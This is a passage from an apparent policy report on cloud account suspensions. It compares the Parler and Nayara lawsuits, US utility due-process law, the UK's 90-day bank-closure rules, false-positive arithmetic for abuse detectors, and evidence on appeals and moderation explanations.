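In the best-known American case, *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington based its decision on the contract. Parler, a social network with very light moderation, had run on AWS since 2018. It grew quickly around the 2020 presidential election and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021.

AWS told the court that it had repeatedly contacted Parler in the preceding weeks about posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had not dealt with them adequately. Parler's chief executive gave a different account, testifying that AWS knew Parler was working on its moderation and even seemed to want to expand their relationship.

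On 6 January, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and Parler reported a 355% increase in installations of its app. The company blamed this surge for a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

On Saturday 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. The email said that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and that its content could incite more violence. AWS shut Parler down that Sunday night. Parler got more warning than the AWS contract promises and a much clearer explanation than Google gave SSLMate, but it had only a weekend to find another host for a service used by millions of people.

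Parler sued on Monday morning and asked the court to issue an emergency order before hearing from AWS. Parler had not shown that it had tried to notify AWS, or explained why it shouldn't have to, so the court made it notify AWS. AWS replied on Tuesday, Parler responded on Wednesday, and Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing by video on Thursday. She refused the order ten days after Parler sued.

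Parler's main contractual argument was that AWS owed it 30 days to fix the problem. One clause let either side terminate for a material breach if the other had not fixed it within 30 days of notice. Parler said AWS first told it about a material breach only hours before the shutdown.

This argument failed because the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend if it determined that Parler was in breach. AWS said it had only suspended the account, while Parler called it a termination, but the judge found the difference didn't matter because AWS could do either under the same conditions. Parler did not deny that posts on its service broke AWS's rules.

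In effect, AWS could choose whether to give a customer the 30 days, because it could rely on the other clause instead. Customers could easily find the first clause reassuring and miss how little it protected them.

Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to weaken a competitor and had wrongly interfered with Parler's business. It offered no evidence of an agreement with Twitter. It argued that AWS had treated it differently from Twitter, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it.

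To get a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided, Parler had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured the order. The judge accepted that being driven out of business can be irreparable harm, but she made no finding on whether Parler would survive. AWS disputed that Parler was likely to go out of business, and Parler had admitted that damages could compensate for much of its loss.

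That admission may have done more harm than it appeared to. AWS's current contract sharply limits what customers can claim. Under terms like these, a judge can refuse to restore a customer's service because money would make up for the loss, and the contract can then prevent the customer from recovering most of that money. A customer seeking an injunction should explain these limits to the judge.

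The judge also gave considerable weight to public safety. Parler said it was improving its moderation, but she noted that restoring the service before that work was finished would bring back similar violent posts. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest required AWS to host such posts, particularly so soon after the attack on the Capitol.

The ruling was only about temporary relief, and the judge did not dismiss Parler's claims. It is also a poor guide to false positives, because Parler could not deny the violations. A company wrongly accused of mining would have a stronger case on the facts, and no violent posts would count against it. But if the contract lets the provider suspend whenever it "reasonably determines" there is a risk, the company may have to show that the provider's judgment was unreasonable, not just mistaken.

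### Nayara Energy v. Microsoft

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services. Nayara's employees could not use their work email, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The company said it had lost access to its own data despite having paid for its licences.

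Business Standard (2025) reported Nayara's claim that Microsoft cut it off without discussion or notice. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue the services while the dispute was pending. Thyagarajan explains in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara relied on a section of India's arbitration law that lets courts protect a party before or during arbitration. Nayara argued that the cutoff had no basis in its contract or in Indian law.

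The Delhi High Court first heard *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025) on 28 July, and nobody appeared for Microsoft. The judge recorded Nayara's arguments but did not order Microsoft to restore anything. He told Nayara to deliver the court papers to Microsoft by the next day and set another hearing for 30 July.

Microsoft restored the services before that hearing, so Nayara's lawyers no longer needed an urgent order. They wanted the main case to continue, but the judge declined to keep it open. The Delhi High Court's second order let Nayara withdraw its petition and file again if necessary, and left "all rights and contentions" open. On 6 August, the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft its grievances and that Microsoft would address them.

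Nayara later said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara got its services back, and the August order gave it a way to raise further complaints. But the court never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract, whether it should have given notice, or whether EU sanctions could justify a cutoff by Microsoft's Indian company, so another customer could not cite the case as a ruling that such cutoffs are unlawful.

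Microsoft restored service within two days of the first hearing, which suggests that the lawsuit helped. But Microsoft might have changed its view of the sanctions on its own, and the reports of the case include no public explanation from the company. If the suit did make the difference, it did so by getting someone at the provider to look at the case again, much as publicity did for SSLMate.

Sanctions also make a court order harder to obtain. If Microsoft reasonably believed that EU law prohibited the service, an Indian order to continue it might have forced Microsoft to break EU law. Advance notice, where the law allows it, would not create the same conflict and could give a customer time to copy its email and records before losing access.

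### Court orders and fast-moving outages

A cloud outage can end before even a fast court acts. Railway's outage ended in under eight hours, before most companies could have hired a lawyer and prepared a claim. Nayara's second hearing came two days after its first, and Parler waited ten days for a decision. American courts can make temporary orders more quickly. They sometimes do so without hearing from the provider, but only if the customer gives a good reason for not notifying it.

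A customer who needs an urgent order must also produce evidence almost immediately. If the provider hasn't named the rule or the facts behind the suspension, the customer may have to guess what to disprove, while the provider holds the records that led to it. A proper statement of reasons would show both the customer and the judge what the provider relied on. The Delhi and Seattle cases also involved companies that could afford urgent litigation, whereas a four-person firm may find that a lawyer costs more than moving to another provider.

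Courts can do more before harm happens. With 30 days' notice, a customer could ask a judge to block the termination while the service was still running. Parler had less than two days' notice, over a weekend, and sued only after AWS had shut it down.

A court could also protect a suspended customer's data. AWS and Google normally keep most of it for at least 30 days, which is long enough for an urgent hearing. A judge who would not order a provider to turn the servers back on might still order it to keep the data or let the customer copy it. This would cost the provider little and would not require it to run a service it considers dangerous. Such an order would be harder to grant if the data included malware or illegal material, but the judge could limit it to ordinary business records.

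## What must power companies and banks do before cutting off a customer?

Judges and lawmakers have spent much longer deciding how electricity companies and banks should cut off customers than how cloud providers should. In the United States, a city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill and must hear the dispute before it turns off the power. In the United Kingdom, a bank that closes a recently opened account must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation. Banks can skip both steps when they suspect serious crime, which is also the hardest kind of case for cloud providers.

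### The Crafts' two electricity bills

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). In October 1972, Willie and Mary Craft moved into a former duplex with two sets of gas and electric meters in Memphis, Tennessee. The next year the city's utility began sending them two bills a month. The Crafts believed it was charging them twice and did not pay the second bill. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did it wrong and the extra bills kept coming. By January 1974 the utility had cut them off five times.

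Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, where employees could not explain the two bills or tell her who could. The utility did have a dispute procedure, in which credit counselors heard disputes first, then supervisors, and finally the board. It processed 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 but had never given customers a written description of the procedure. In its final notice, the utility told customers only to pay by a certain date or lose service. Some customers also got a flyer with a number to call about disputes, but about 40% of customers got one that mentioned only difficulty in paying.

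The Court ruled six to three for the Crafts. It held that a cutoff notice must tell customers where, when and to whom they can take a disputed bill. Customers must also have a chance before the cutoff to present their case to an employee authorized to correct mistakes, though an informal conversation is enough. The Crafts had also asked for an impartial decision-maker and a written decision, but the Court did not decide whether customers are ever entitled to those.

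The review had to come before the cutoff because restoring the power later does not make up for the time without it. Losing heat or water even briefly can endanger someone's health. Mistakes were fairly common. The Court pointed to utilities' reliance on computers and to figures from New York, where 16% of the complaints state regulators investigated led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. Most disputes involved too little money to justify a lawsuit, and a customer who could not afford the bill could not pay it first and claim a refund afterward. The utility already waited at least 30 days after sending a bill before cutting anyone off, so it had time for a meeting.

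Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the ruling patronised customers. The notice carried a phone number, and the 30 or 40 employees who answered it could each delay a cutoff for three days. He also thought the utility would be careful because Tennessee law made it liable for damages if it cut someone off over a wrong bill. That argument is much weaker for cloud customers, because contracts like AWS's sharply limit damages. Many small firms on Azure or Google Cloud would be better off with a phone line whose staff could postpone a cutoff.

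### Public and private utilities

The Constitution protected the Crafts because the city of Memphis owned the utility. Four years earlier, a customer of a privately owned utility had lost in the US Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974). Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* recounts that the company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, in October 1971, claiming that she had not paid. According to EBSCO's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, she argued that a heavily regulated company with a partial monopoly owed her due process. The Court disagreed because the state was not closely enough involved in the cutoff itself.

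Cloud providers are even less like a government than Metropolitan Edison was, since they don't need a state certificate to serve an area. Their customers can cite Memphis Light as a good model but can't enforce it. Legislators can impose similar procedures on private companies, and EBSCO notes that later laws have modified the effect of the Jackson decision.

Even if a city owned the servers, customers on AWS's standard agreement would struggle to show a right to continued service that the Constitution could protect. The Crafts had a legal claim to continued service because Tennessee let utilities terminate it only for good cause, but AWS can end its standard agreement without cause.

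### The three-part test

To decide what the utility owed the Crafts, the Court used a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man named Eldridge who had lost his disability benefits. The US Supreme Court said that judges should weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's own interest, including the cost of those safeguards

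The Court ruled that Eldridge wasn't entitled to the hearing he wanted before his disability payments stopped. The agency already sent people a summary of the evidence and let them reply in writing, and it would pay Eldridge everything he had missed if he won later. The wait for a final decision could exceed a year, but these benefits did not depend on financial need. The Court had earlier required a full hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because a poor family could lose "the very means by which to live" while it waited.

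The test works roughly like a cost calculation. Suppose one in 100 payment suspensions is a mistake, each mistake costs the customer $5,000, and a review beforehand would catch half of them. Reviews would then save customers an average of $25 per planned suspension, so they would be worth doing if each cost less than that. The Court did not limit its test to money, and a clinic's loss of access to its patients' records would be hard to price.

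If a provider cuts off a cloud customer over an overdue bill, the customer's whole business may stop for a few days. The provider may have made a mistake, such as crediting a payment to the wrong account, and a billing employee can often check this in minutes. Waiting adds to the unpaid usage, but the provider can limit its loss by refusing to start new servers while the existing ones keep running. The test therefore favours a warning, a way to dispute the bill and a review before the shutdown. Microsoft already promises 30 days' notice for unpaid bills under its online subscription agreement, so the delay is evidently affordable. The argument is weaker for a day-old account with a suspicious credit card and a rapidly growing bill.

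Now suppose an intruder has hijacked an accounting firm's account and is using its server to flood a hospital's website with traffic. The firm has just as much to lose, but every minute of delay harms the hospital. The provider can measure the traffic, so it is unlikely to be wrong about the attack, though it may be wrong about who is responsible. It would need to stop the traffic whatever the firm said.

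American law has long accepted that some emergencies can't wait for a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize spoiled food from a cold-storage company without first hearing from the owner, who could challenge the seizure afterward. By the same reasoning, when a firm's server is attacking other systems, the cloud provider should immediately disconnect only that server, tell the firm right away and review the case quickly. The attack doesn't justify deleting the firm's data.

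### The UK's 90-day rule for bank accounts

British banks are private companies, so their duties come from legislation. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) introduced new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. They cover open-ended contracts for payment services, such as those for ordinary bank accounts, made on or after that date. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, has since updated its guidance to match, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document to reflect new rules* (2026).

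A bank must now send a notice at least 90 days before it closes such an account. The notice must explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

Banks previously had to give at least two months' notice and did not have to explain their decision. HM Treasury concluded in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) that two months was too short, because people and businesses could struggle to find another provider in time. Some customers had received even less notice, partly because the old rules were ambiguous. The government did not try to decide which customers a bank must keep. The minister introducing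 the rules in the House of Lords called closures "generally commercial decisions" but said banks must treat customers fairly, according to Hansard's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

| Why the bank is closing the account | 90 days' notice? | Explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial reasons | Yes | Yes |
| The customer committed certain offences against staff, such as harassment | No, but the bank must send a notice without delay | Yes |
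| The customer gave incorrect information, without which the bank would have refused the account | No, but the bank must send a notice without delay | Yes |
| The bank can't complete the customer checks that money-laundering law requires | No | No |
| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime | No | No |
| The bank reasonably believes the customer's trade probably involves an offence, and that the account played a part | No | No |
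| Immigration law, a minister or the regulator requires the closure | No | No |

The exception for serious crime is broader than the government first planned. Under a draft of the rules, banks would have needed a reasonable belief that a crime was involved. The industry said this was too hard to meet, and HM Treasury lowered the standard to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Treasury expects the rules as a whole to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It did not put a monetary value on the benefits, so its figures can't be used to judge whether the rules are worth the cost.

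Contracts made before 28 April 2026 stay on two months' notice unless the payment provider chooses to apply the new rules, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New termination provisions for PSR contracts*. Businesses above the smallest size can also agree to waive the new protections. If a law on cloud services allowed this, cloud providers could put the waiver in their standard terms, and many medium-sized firms would accept it without noticing.

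The 90-day rule applies to ending a contract, so it is closer to a cloud termination than to a suspension. A separate British rule covers blocking a payment card over suspected fraud. The bank must tell the customer and give its reasons before blocking the card if it can, or immediately afterward if it can't, unless doing so would compromise security or break the law. It must unblock or replace the card once the problem is over. The card rule is a better model for a hijacked cloud account because it lets the bank act within seconds but still requires an explanation.

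### Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman

Customers must complain to the bank before they go to the ombudsman. The bank has eight weeks to answer, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank accounts*. Under the old two-month notice, waiting for that answer could use up nearly all the time before the account closed. With 90 days' notice, a customer who complains immediately has about five weeks left to go to the ombudsman if the bank takes the full eight weeks. The ombudsman may take longer than that to decide.

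The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* lists what the ombudsman usually considers in such a case, including the bank's explanation and supporting evidence, any relevant internal policies, the notice letter, and whether the customer could use the account during the notice period. If it finds that the bank was wrong, it can tell the bank to cover the customer's losses, pay compensation for distress or reopen the account. The page still states that banks don't have to explain a closure, which is out of date for newer contracts.

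An ordinary cloud customer has nothing comparable, even under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Tipping-off rules

The law sometimes forbids a bank to explain why it cut off a customer. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it, and the bank passes these reports to the National Crime Agency. Telling the customer about a report is a crime, called tipping off, if it is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The rule is meant to stop a launderer from moving the money or destroying records.

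It can also harm innocent customers. Suppose a furniture importer receives an unusually large payment from a new buyer abroad. The bank's software flags the payment, an employee reports it, and the bank decides to close the account. An invoice might explain the payment, but the importer doesn't know that anyone needs to see one.

Other laws override the 2025 regulations only "to the extent of the conflict", so a bank that can't lawfully give its reasons might still have to give 90 days' notice and explain how to complain. This may not help the importer, because a bank doesn't have to send a notice at all if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, which includes money laundering.

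Critics say this secrecy also hides closures that have nothing to do with crime. Resolver's *Closed accounts* says mistakes by software or staff can cause closures. A customer who is told nothing can't tell whether the bank made a mistake or suspects a crime. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* describes innocent people who lost their accounts without warning over suspected fraud and then had warning markers placed against them by Cifas, a fraud-prevention service. *Banks accused of closing accounts of innocent customers* (Lunn, 2023) reported that Which? had found banks in the wrong in more than three in ten closures taken to the ombudsman. That figure covers only customers who complained, so the share of all closures that are wrong could be much lower.

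Banks have a reason to stay silent in some innocent cases. If they explained every closure except the suspicious ones, a launderer could infer from silence that the bank had noticed. The new rules make this somewhat worse because banks must now explain ordinary closures. But banks may also stay silent for other reasons, such as a failed identity check or an instruction from a minister, so silence doesn't prove that anyone has reported the customer.

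Banks can sometimes give a partial answer. Resolver suggests that customers ask whether particular transactions caused the closure and offer to explain them, since the bank may be able to rule those out. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank under no obligation to give reason for closing account* (2026) describes a New Zealand case in which a bank told a customer, Dave, that it had closed his accounts after an anti-money-laundering review, but not what it had found. The bank's terms let it close accounts without giving a reason, and Dave withdrew his complaint.

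The main UK tipping-off offence applies to banks and other businesses covered by money-laundering law, but not normally to cloud providers. A court may order a provider to keep a particular investigation secret, and there are separate arguments for secrecy about AI misuse. Otherwise, a provider that refuses to explain a suspension for spam or cryptocurrency mining usually does so by choice.

### How cloud customers differ

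A household that keeps its electricity for another month while disputing a bill rarely endangers anyone, but an attacker with a rented server can harm thousands of people within minutes. A warning could also give the attacker time to copy stolen data or move to another provider.

Banks face a similar danger, because a thief can empty an account in minutes, but they must check who their customers are, whereas a cloud provider may know only an email address and a card number, both possibly stolen. Sending 90 days' notice to an account that a criminal opened this morning would protect nobody. Notice could protect a company that has paid its bills for five years, even if there has recently been unusual activity on its account.

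Cloud customers also differ in how easily they can leave. The Crafts could not buy electricity from another company. A firm with a simple website and a backup elsewhere might be online with a new provider the same day, but a firm that built its product around one provider's database may need months to rewrite it. Spreading systems across several companies may not protect a customer either, as Railway discovered. The existence of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much a cutoff would harm a particular customer.

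Changing banks is often simpler than changing cloud providers, because money works the same way at the new bank. A cloud customer who gets all its data back may still have to rebuild the software that uses it. If two months is too short to find another bank, the 30 days that AWS gives when it ends a contract without a reason is very short for a customer with a complicated system.

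## Do reasons and appeals correct mistakes and reduce violations?

Appeals correct many mistakes on social media, where users win a large share of the disputes that an independent reviewer examines. Explanations seem to reduce later violations, although the evidence is mixed. Almost none of this research comes from cloud services, so it gives providers good reason to test these procedures but is weaker evidence of how well they would work.

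### Why accurate detectors suspend innocent customers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloud provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Even a detector this good would wrongly flag 4,950 accounts and miss 100 abusive ones.

The detector flags 9,900 of the provider's 10,000 abusive accounts and 4,950 of its 990,000 innocent ones. If the provider suspends every flagged account, one suspension in three is a mistake, even though the detector classifies 99.5% of accounts correctly.

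This happens because innocent customers outnumber abusers 99 to 1. A tiny error rate in a very large group can produce almost as many flags as a high detection rate in a small one. The same detector does worse when abuse is rarer:

| Share of accounts that are abusive | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of suspensions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 4,750 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 33% |
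| 0.1% | 990 | 4,995 | 83% |

Google's statement that it is extremely rare for innocent, intentional behaviour to be flagged could therefore be true and still offer little comfort to suspended customers. In the 1% example, 199 out of 200 innocent customers are unaffected, but a suspended customer needs to know what share of suspensions are wrong.

The provider could make the detector more cautious. If the detector caught 90% of abusers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent customers, only about one suspension in ten would be a mistake. But it would miss 1,000 abusive accounts instead of 100. Missing that many might be acceptable if they were mining cryptocurrency, but much less so if they were attacking hospitals.

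Staff could also check flagged accounts before suspending them. At ten minutes each, checking all 14,850 would take 2,475 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. That seems modest for a provider with a million customers, although harder cases would take longer and some attacks have to be stopped within ten minutes.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the provider ran the detector every week and each result were independent, about 23% of innocent customers would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, a detector tends to flag the same unusual customers again, so the mistakes would affect fewer customers but some would be wrongly flagged several times, as SSLMate may have been.

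### What a 30% reversal rate measures

The largest set of appeal figures comes from the EU, in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Internal appeals can evidently change many decisions, even though the company that made the decision also hears the appeal.

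As with Anthropic's bans, the share of appeals that succeed does not measure how often decisions are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, and this selection can make the share higher or lower than the true error rate.

In the invented example, suppose half of the wrongly suspended customers and one in ten abusers appeal, and the reviewers decide every case correctly. The provider grants 2,475 of 3,465 appeals, or 71%. Now suppose only one in ten wrongly suspended customers appeals, because the notices reach few of them, while half of the abusers appeal. The provider grants 495 of 5,445 appeals, or 9%.

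In both cases, one suspension in three was a mistake. The provider with the 9% success rate leaves 4,455 innocent customers suspended, even though it looks far more accurate.

Appeal success rates vary widely between companies. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers the blogging service Tumblr, lists 3,488 approved user appeals and 3,935 rejected ones, a success rate of 47% excluding duplicates. Automattic counts an appeal as approved even if it only alters the decision, so some of these users may have received a lighter penalty rather than a full reversal. Anthropic's rate was 10.6% in early 2026.

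A separate reversal rate for fully automated decisions would be more useful to cloud customers, but platforms' data on automation is unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but described the corresponding actions in the EU database as not fully automated.

Differences in who appeals are another reason the 30% figure can't be applied to cloud suspensions. A business that has lost its servers has much more reason to appeal than someone who has lost a post, so more innocent customers would appeal. But a blocked login could stop some of them, so it isn't clear whether the rate for cloud suspensions would be higher or lower.

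### What independent reviewers find

Users of online platforms in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, an option that cloud customers usually lack. These bodies rule for users in most cases, but many of those wins are defaults, where the platform didn't supply the material the reviewers needed and nobody examined whether the original decision was right.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest of these bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 cases and overruled the platform in 59% of those. The other 7,378 were default decisions against the platform, made without seeing the content. Including them raises the overall rate to 88%, which greatly exaggerates what the reviewers found.

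| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled in those decisions | Defaults for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up after a complaint | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

Account suspensions are the closest equivalent to cloud suspensions, but they have by far the weakest data. The centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, and usually doesn't receive it. Some platforms say they can't find the content. Others send the account's profile text, which is of little use. If platforms are more likely to send material when they have a strong case, the 35% understates how often their suspensions are wrong, but there are too few cases to tell.

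The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts. Hungary's dispute body rejected cases in which a platform had suspended an account after it was hacked, because it could find no separate decision to review. The figures therefore leave out the users whose situation is most like that of a company with a hijacked cloud account.

More recent results show a higher overturn rate, but this doesn't show that platforms were suspending more innocent users, because the rate includes complaints about posts they refused to remove. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, and a 74% overturn rate where reviewers saw the content. That rate is based on nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). More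 than 1,000 of the cases involved suspected scams that platforms had refused to remove, and the centre found that 86% of these broke the rules, which means the platforms had been too lenient.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, has a smaller gap between its headline figure and its results in cases it reviewed. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases in 2025, but in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its service is needed. Even so, both bodies overruled platforms in most disputes they could examine properly.

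According to the Commission's summary, dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases. That figure combines defaults with decisions on the merits.

### Winning a dispute and getting the account back

A favourable ruling doesn't always help the user, because these bodies can't force a platform to follow it. At User Rights, TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues report that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok, 53% involving LinkedIn and less than 7% involving Meta.

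At the start of a case, User Rights shows the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decision at that point, before any ruling, in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and around 2% at another, so a user's chance of a correction depends heavily on whether the company takes the invitation seriously. This is encouraging for cloud customers, since a provider could have its own staff seriously reconsider a decision without any outside body.

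Outside review is also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case in the year to March 2026, and a small company without its servers might close in that time. The centre has since cut its average by two weeks. Automatically restoring cloud accounts after a missed deadline would be a poor way to speed up decisions, because it could put an attacker's servers back online.

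The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but is still developing. It identifies the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among the main problems.

### Whether appeals improve the first decision

An appeal system could prevent mistakes as well as correct them, if companies made more careful decisions to avoid losing appeals. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this in 2018 and 2019 with a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the provider's decisions became more accurate when users could take a dispute to an outside body whose decision bound the provider.

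The experiment depended on how disputes were paid for. The user paid a significant fee to complain. If the user won, the provider refunded the fee and paid the dispute body. This gave users a reason to bring only good cases and the provider a reason to avoid mistakes.

In the EU system, by contrast, decisions aren't binding, all eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays even when it wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages many disputes at the expense of quality. They are involved with an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms on the subject, and platforms have an interest in fewer disputes. But Sullivan and colleagues are right that the laboratory result doesn't show that free, non-binding appeals make platforms more accurate.

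A cloud provider already has some reason to avoid mistakes, because it loses revenue when it drives away a good customer. That incentive is strong when the customer is a company like Railway and very weak when the customer spends $20 a month. A fee would also work badly for a customer whose business is offline and whose payment card the provider has just rejected.

### Whether explanations reduce later violations

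An explanation can help an innocent customer prove that the provider made a mistake. The figures from dispute bodies don't show whether it does, because they don't compare users who received a clear explanation with users who received a vague one. Research on explanations has mostly examined instead whether people who learn why they were punished break fewer rules afterward.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), the best-known study, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Volunteer moderators run Reddit's thousands of separate communities, and they sometimes explain why they removed a post. The researchers used software to sort these explanations by topic, then used statistical models to relate them to what each user did next. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators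 had no significant advantage over those from automated accounts.

That last finding matters for cost because a provider could automatically send specific reasons to every suspended customer. But the study didn't assign explanations at random. Moderators may explain decisions more often to users who seem likely to improve, and a statistical model can only adjust for differences that appear in the data.

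The wording probably matters too. When people who run online forums discussed the study in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, one complained that a label such as "inappropriate" needed more structure. Cloud customers have the same problem with "suspicious activity". Large platforms are often vague too. Earlier research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that in most of their entries in the EU database, these platforms report a breach of the terms of service without identifying the provision.

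Explanations may work partly by making the decision seem fair. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a survey of Reddit users, found that those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to intend to post again. This fits the theory of procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which holds that people follow rules more readily when they think the authorities enforce them fairly. But a survey can't show that fairness caused the improvement in users' attitudes, and users who intend to post again may still break the rules.

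A newer study with a smaller sample supports the earlier result. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. After moderators removed their posts, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that others rated more highly. Both patterns were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines.

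The article suggests that removing a post may teach people because they can keep posting, whereas bans often cause resentment and defiance. A cloud suspension is more like a ban. A customer whose servers are off can't immediately apply the lesson, and may move to another provider. The Reddit results are therefore more relevant to warnings and narrow restrictions, such as AWS's response to a leaked key, than to the suspension of a whole account.

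### Studies with weaker or contrary results

Other studies are less encouraging. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit. Deleting a comment made its author less likely to break the rules immediately afterward, but the study found no evidence of other improvements in behaviour. It tested removal itself, so it provides little evidence about explanations, but it suggests that people may learn from a penalty only to avoid the next one.

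*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It compared different kinds of removal message, but did not compare sending a message with sending none. For routine violations, a more elaborate explanation was associated with less rule-breaking later. For serious violations, such as harmful or illegal content, a more elaborate explanation could backfire, and messages that appealed to the good of the community worked better.

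This result calls for caution. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. With millions of events, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Their finding about automated accounts was more consistent. Users who heard from a bot were more likely to keep posting without further violations than users who heard from a named moderator or a shared moderators' account.

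The Reddit study measured later behaviour, so it can't show how many wrongly accused people an explanation helped. It therefore isn't a good reason for a cloud provider to say less to customers accused of serious abuse. An innocent customer accused of attacking other computers needs the facts more than one accused of a minor breach, because the accusation is more damaging and harder to disprove.

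Post Guidance is a tool that gives users reasons before a violation. It checks a Reddit post as the user writes it and shows any community rule the post seems to break. In an experiment reported in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), the tool reduced removals by Reddit's automatic moderation software by 34.9%. But among users who went on to submit a post, human moderators removed 17.7% more posts than in the comparison group, and the paper describes the overall effect as null.

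The researchers think that some people gave up when they saw that their post broke a rule, and that others changed theirs just enough to get past the software, so human moderators had to catch it.

### Honest customers and abusers

The two groups in the Post Guidance experiment correspond to two kinds of cloud customer, and the same explanation in a notice could help both. A small firm that has left a server open to misuse may not know it has done anything wrong, and would learn from the explanation what to fix. An abuser who learns that the provider flagged a sudden jump in processor use may keep the next mining program below that level.

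Most of the Reddit studies can't distinguish between these responses. Zhou and colleagues count a user as compliant if they keep posting at something like their usual rate and moderators rarely act against them again. Both users who accept the rule and users who learn to hide violations fit that definition. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work has the same problem. A fall in detected violations therefore shows better compliance only if detection still works. This matters more for cloud providers, whose abusers often have money at stake, than for forums where members forget a formatting rule.

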